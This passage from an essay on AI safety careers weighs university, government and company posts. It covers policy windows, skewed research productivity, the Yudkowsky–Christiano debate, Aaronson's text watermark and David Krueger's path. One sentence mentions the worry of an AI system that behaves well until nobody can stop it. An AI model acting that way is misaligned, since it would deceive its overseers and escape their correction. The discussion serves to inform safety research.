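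Federal politics also limits what experts can achieve in the states. The California experts published their report while politicians in Washington were trying to restrict state AI laws, according to Government Technology's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*. A federal law that overrode SB 53 could undo the report's effect even if no one had answered its arguments.

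British governments have been more receptive, but their priorities have also changed. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later that year, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, announced that she would step down after political pressure to focus on defence (Times Higher Education, *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, 2025). The institute had previously worked on subjects such as health and the environment. Academics whose institutes depend on government funding can lose some control over what they study, even if they never join the civil service.

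The usual reply is that advice has to be ready before politicians want it. The political scientist John Kingdon described "policy windows", short periods in which a problem has everyone's attention and politicians look for a solution that already exists. The dates in 2026 support this. Less than eleven weeks passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack and the signing of the accord, while the California experts needed nine months for their report. A similar group appointed the day after the attack would still have been collecting evidence when the accord was signed.

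Insiders can also be in place before a government decides to act. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's founders and a leading figure behind the Bletchley summit, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). He must therefore have started around the time ChatGPT appeared, and was already there when the prime minister decided in 2023 to hold a summit. AISI has also outlasted the Conservative government that created it, and the Labour government still runs it.

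This reply is right about timing, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The accord includes outside auditors, and the California experts had recommended something similar 15 months earlier, but company leaders had also been asking for outside evaluators. Even if the experts deserve some credit, politicians took the idea and left out the legal obligation, much as California's legislators had removed the audits. Preparation can affect which options politicians have, but they still decide how strict to be. The next window may also never open, or may open only after a catastrophe that the advice was meant to prevent.

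### Leaving a university for government

An academic can write part of an expert report without leaving her job, and the report counts for something on her record. But a full-time government post leaves her less time for her own research, and she may not be able to publish some of the most interesting results. At first, about 80% of Irving's advisory work was on one technical subject, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, about 80% of it was on broad questions across AISI. That breadth suits people who like variety, but hiring committees look for a series of papers on one subject.

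An academic who joins the government also loses some freedom to speak. British civil servants have to be politically impartial and can't campaign against government policy. A professor who wants to tell the public that a minister is wrong should probably stay at the university. If she worked in government, she could still tell the minister privately, and he may be more likely to listen.

Whether a researcher who leaves for government can return to academia depends mainly on when she leaves. Many American universities let tenured professors take unpaid leave for public service, often for up to two years, so they can try government without giving up their posts. Someone on the tenure track risks more. If she has six years to build a publication record and spends two of them on work she can't publish, she loses a third of her time unless the university extends her deadline. A new PhD who goes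 straight into government has no post to return to, and will compete for one against people who have published throughout.

The people whose moves we know about found other work easily. Krueger moved to his post in Montreal. Jade Leung, who was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she will be AISI's vice-chair and a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. But Leung's fellowship is not a permanent faculty post, and these are prominent people whom many employers would want. A junior official with two years of confidential memos and no recent papers would probably find it much easier to move to a think tank or company than back to a university.

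## How exceptional ability changes the choice

People as prominent as Jade Leung can change career paths fairly easily. Gifted people who are less well known have more to lose from a wrong choice, and the right choice depends on what they are gifted at.

Someone with research talent but no record mainly needs good problems and a mentor who can tell them when they are wrong, and a doctoral programme can provide both. A researcher with a proven record may do better in a company, which might hire them into a role that helps decide how much computing power goes to safety, whereas a university would probably start them as an assistant professor. Fame is most useful to someone who has no employer to protect, so it favours a tenured post or running their own nonprofit. Someone unusually persuasive might do most in government, where few people can explain a technical danger to a minister. These abilities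 often come separately, and a brilliant mathematician may be bad at persuading ministers.

### How much better the best researchers are

If a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, losing one of them greatly reduces that value, because the next candidate would produce much less. A distribution is called heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose 100 people apply for a post. If their output follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 15, the best applicant produces about 138 on average and the runner-up about 132. Hiring the best one adds only 4%. Suppose instead that output follows a power law, in which the chance that someone produces more than x units is proportional to 1/x^α. The best applicant then typically (at the median) outproduces the runner-up by a factor of:

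2^(1/α)

If α is 2, she produces 41% more. The factor is the same whether 100 people apply or 10,000.

Some fields really are this unequal. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, account for more than two thirds of the total market value. But across the fields they compared, the top 1% accounted for anywhere from 4% to over 80% of the total.

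80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) begins with a commonly quoted figure, that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%. That would give the top 10% about 36% of all citations if the figure compares averages, or 83% if it compares totals. A clearer figure comes from Mathias Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen, who found in 2021 that the most-cited 1% of scientists held 21% of citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000. 80,000 Hours thinks people often fail to appreciate such differences, but also often oversell them.

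It is less clear that output follows a power law. Spain, Credé and colleagues argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* (2017) that a well-known claim of this kind does not follow from its evidence. One alternative is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. A few people can still produce much of the output, but the best applicant's lead over the runner-up tends to shrink as more people apply, which makes her easier to replace.

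A heavy tail in research output does not prove that the people in it are exceptionally able, because an early success brings grants and students, which bring more successes. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) treat it as an open question when such inequality reflects accumulated skill and when runaway advantage. Their cases range from fighter pilots to American professors competing for federal grants. Luck also makes it hard to identify exceptional researchers in advance. Suppose a young researcher's output is ten times the typical figure, but only half the variation in output, on a logarithmic scale, comes from lasting differences between researchers. The best guess for her future output is then √10 times the typical figure, or about three times.

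Some of the best evidence on whether star scientists can be replaced comes from what happens after they die. Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly, and reported in 2010 that their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and stayed lower. The team later found that outsiders published more in a star's field after the death. So other people partly replaced the stars in their fields, but not for their co-authors.

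This evidence concerns papers and citations, and nobody has measured whether reductions in catastrophic risk are as concentrated. If they are, an exceptional researcher can achieve more on any route. Exceptional ability also weakens one argument for a university, that the runner-up for a general faculty post would probably never work on the risk. Suppose an ordinary good researcher would produce 10 units of relevant work in a company, where her replacement would produce 8. In a university she would produce 7, and the runner-up would produce none. She therefore adds 2 in the company and 7 in the university. Somebody five times as productive adds 42 in the company (50 − 8) and 35 in the university, so where she works best matters more than who would replace her.

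### Yudkowsky's doubts about proven geniuses

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that brilliance in other fields carries over to alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that you "cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" and expect great alignment work.

Yudkowsky used "legible" to mean that other people can easily see what someone has achieved. A mathematician can usually find out fairly soon whether a proof works, and he thought that people who excel with such quick feedback might not do as well without it. He also thought they had chosen fields where their genius would show, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. He believed the ability to do alignment research was rare in any group, and that neither the recruits nor their funders could tell good work from bad. But he conceded that very talented people,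 especially in their twenties, had a better chance than a random person if they were truly interested and had done the reading.

If he is right, universities have a problem too, because their hiring committees select for achievements that are easy to see.

Paul Christiano accepted part of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties, and that researchers would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for the highest-level questions, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. But he thought researchers could still learn a lot from experiments, for example on toy models of alignment failures. He attributed Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is hard largely to Yudkowsky's own experience of working on it, and thought Yudkowsky's claims about how research works had little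 basis in the history of science or in research experience.

The argument depends on how much feedback alignment research can get. Researchers get more now than in 2022, because AI agents can test a remedy for a known fault in half an hour. This supports Christiano's case for research on current models. It helps less with the problem that worries Yudkowsky most, a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

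Yudkowsky also said he had little hope for people who needed someone else's argument to notice the danger. A reader of Christiano's reply called this view "insane" and pointed out that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change themselves. The comparison seems right, at least for methodical fields, where most good researchers learned of their problem from a teacher.

*Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) proposed a fellowship to test the claim directly. It would pay people like the mathematician Terence Tao perhaps $5 million for a year's work on alignment. Leading alignment researchers would choose the fellows, which partly answers the worry that funders can't judge talent. Colbourn admitted that great achievements owe something to luck and that ability in one field may not carry over to another.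 Michael Jordan, for example, never became a top baseball player. Colbourn approached people who might have run the fellowship, but none took it on, so it has not been tried. By March 2023 he thought a global moratorium was more urgent.

### Mathematicians and physicists who switched

A few people have switched without $5 million. Scott Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was known for his work on the limits of quantum computers. Colbourn says that readers of Aaronson's blog asked him what it would take to get him to work on alignment, and that OpenAI then made him an offer. When Filan (2023) interviewed him, he was spending a year there as a visiting scientist. Aaronson writes in *Openness on OpenAI* that he ended up taking two years of leave.

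His best-known project there was a watermark for text written by AI. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software normally picks one at random. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and changed how the software picks. Let pᵢ be the probability of word i, and let rᵢ be a number between 0 and 1 that a secret key generates from the preceding words. The software chooses the word with the highest value of:

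rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

To someone without the key, each word still seems to come up with probability pᵢ, so the text reads normally. Anyone with the key can check whether the chosen words have suspiciously high values of r.

OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared that customers would dislike watermarks and leave. Google DeepMind deployed something extremely similar but has given few people access to the detector, as Aaronson complains in *Theory and AI Alignment*. His case shows that a theorist can move into AI and soon invent something practical. But roughly as Yudkowsky would have predicted, he chose a problem with a clear test of success, and identifying machine-written text has little to do with loss of control.

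Christiano fits Yudkowsky's concession better. He was one of Aaronson's undergraduates at MIT, and they wrote a paper on quantum money together. According to Aaronson, Christiano then worked part-time on AI safety while doing a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley. He later left quantum computing and helped start OpenAI's safety group. He was young and interested, and he had spent years on AI safety before he switched. His work on human feedback had a large effect, though people still disagree about whether that effect was good.

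Physicists have also done well in AI. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor at Johns Hopkins, helped discover how predictably language models improve with size, and later co-founded Anthropic. The discovery helped companies build more capable models, so a talented physicist can succeed in AI research without making AI safer.

Money alone may not get exceptional researchers to change fields. Colbourn notes that Huawei had recruited four Fields Medalists, all of whom stayed close to their earlier research. Nobody seems to have counted the mathematicians who tried alignment and went back to mathematics, so the known cases probably make switching look easier than it is.

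### The odds of a faculty post

Most gifted people first have to worry about whether a university will hire them. There seem to be no published odds of this for strong machine learning graduates. Surveys record where new PhDs go, but not how many wanted a faculty post and failed to get one.

By a rough calculation, a doctoral graduate who competes for a professorship has about a 7% chance of getting one. A professor who always has eight doctoral students, each taking five years, produces 48 graduates in a 30-year career. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of them can replace her. If 70% go straight to companies, about 14 are left to compete for her post. Real odds should be better, because most professors have fewer students, computer science departments have grown, and universities without doctoral programmes also hire. The odds of getting a post at a top 20 university are worse.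 A strong graduate's chances may be several times the average, but failure would still be likely.

An exceptionally able researcher may lose little by trying for a top academic post and failing. When David Krueger explained his choice of academia in *AI x-risk reduction* in 2021, a reader pointed out that someone who fails to get such a post can still become a research scientist at a company. The academic and industry paths are nearly the same until then, apart from about two years of postdoctoral work.

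A two-year delay matters more now than it did in 2021. If the value of safety work falls tenfold per decade, doing it two years later reduces its value by 37%. An exceptional candidate can avoid the delay by applying to universities and companies in the same season, as Rowan Zellers did. But the research job she falls back on may not be in safety, because places on safety teams are harder to get.

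### Krueger's career

Krueger is a useful case because he explained in advance how he planned to influence other people as a professor. The work also suited him because he did not like coding much, preferred managing people, writing and giving talks, and did not want a boss.

He began studying machine learning in Montreal in 2013, partly to find out whether experts could explain why he shouldn't worry about extinction. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that hardly anyone in the field had thought about it or had good counterarguments. He became a professor at Cambridge in 2021. In 2023 he initiated the Statement on AI Risk and joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

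Krueger left the institute in early 2024, after about six months, mainly, he said, because he could not continue his public outreach there and the work seemed inadequate to the risk. He thought its safety testing was immature and gave false assurance. Geoffrey Irving judged the institute much more favourably. In *Reflections on AISI*, he credits it with sharpening the discussion of AI risk in the British government, in partner governments and among the public. They disagree partly about whether testing works, but Krueger also wanted to speak to the public, while Irving was content to advise officials.

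Krueger moved to the University of Montreal in 2024, and in November 2025 he announced that his new nonprofit, Evitable, was hiring. Evitable campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence, for instance through an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He has kept his university post. CIFAR's *David Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor with a research chair he received in 2025, and the introduction to Krueger's (2026) essay in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* describes him as a professor and Evitable's chief executive.

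Krueger's academic career helps the campaign. When Evitable asked for donations, it named its founder's credentials as one of three things that set it apart from similar groups. One donor was impressed that Krueger had started the Statement, trained under Yoshua Bengio and written a paper with Geoffrey Hinton.

It is too early to say whether the campaign works. Evitable hoped to turn the November 2026 US midterms into a referendum on frontier AI, but warned donors that the campaign might instead make the subject more partisan. Krueger's public appearance with Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington shows that he can get attention, but not that he has changed a policy.

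So far, his career supports treating academia as a base for other work more than as a goal in itself. He kept the professorship but put much of his effort into work that no tenure committee would require. This is consistent with his 2021 plan, but the path is hard to copy. He took about eight years to get from the start of his training to Cambridge, and according to the podcast For Humanity, he now thinks there are less than five years left to change course. A student who shares that view wouldn't have time to build the same base.

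### A mathematics undergraduate

Suppose a gifted mathematics undergraduate has won competitions but never done research. Her results show that she can solve problems stated by others, but AI agents are getting good at that too. She should find out whether she can do more than that without committing much time, perhaps by spending a summer on a safety question that has no established method, with a mentor who criticises her work every week.

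If that goes well, a doctorate is a good next step, as long as she can work on the risk from her first year. She should choose it for the research she would do as a student and treat a professorship as a bonus. Interest in safety is no longer unusual in computer science departments. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that it was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". The undergraduate may therefore interest a supervisor easily but struggle to get much of their time.

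If no good supervisor who works on AI risk offers an exceptionally able student a place, she would do better with a good mentor at a nonprofit or a company than with a famous professor who would give her four years of problems unrelated to it.

### A new doctor with two offers

A new PhD graduate with offers from both a university and a company's safety team no longer faces the low odds of getting such a job, which should worry an undergraduate. Her choice depends much more on how long useful work will remain possible. Suppose she would add 5 units of useful work a year at the company. At the university she would add 3 a year for five years, then 10 a year as her graduates started work. Either job would add 35 units over seven years. The university is therefore better only if useful work remains possible for more than seven years, and the break-even point comes later if early work is worth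 more than late work.

Because forecast AI timelines are so short, she should probably join the company. Krueger himself agreed in 2021 that someone inside the project that first builds transformative AI would have more influence than a professor outside it, though it is hard to predict which project that will be. She should also ask the university to hold its offer for a year, which many computer science departments will do. If there were good evidence that she had ten useful years left instead of five, she should probably choose the university.

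She may also have reasons that these calculations leave out. One of the two main reasons Zellers gave for choosing OpenAI was that San Francisco was a great city for him and his partner. She is unlikely to stay for seven years in a job that makes her miserable.

### A famous professor

A famous senior professor gains little from another paper, and Yudkowsky may be right that she would not do great alignment research. But she can use her reputation immediately. She should normally keep her post, because tenure lets her criticise companies and ministers. She should also spend much more of her time giving public advice and bringing her colleagues and students into the field.

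She could keep up with the newest systems by taking leave from her professorship to work inside a company, as Aaronson did. If she wants to be an independent critic, a government institute or an unpaid visit would be better, because a company salary would make her easier to dismiss as an insider. She would need to agree beforehand on what she could say in public.

If a company or government offered her real authority, such as the power to delay a release or a job running a regulator with that power, she should probably leave the university. Very few people get such an offer, and she might get one only because she is famous. An advisory post with a grand title but no power over releases would not be a good enough reason to leave.
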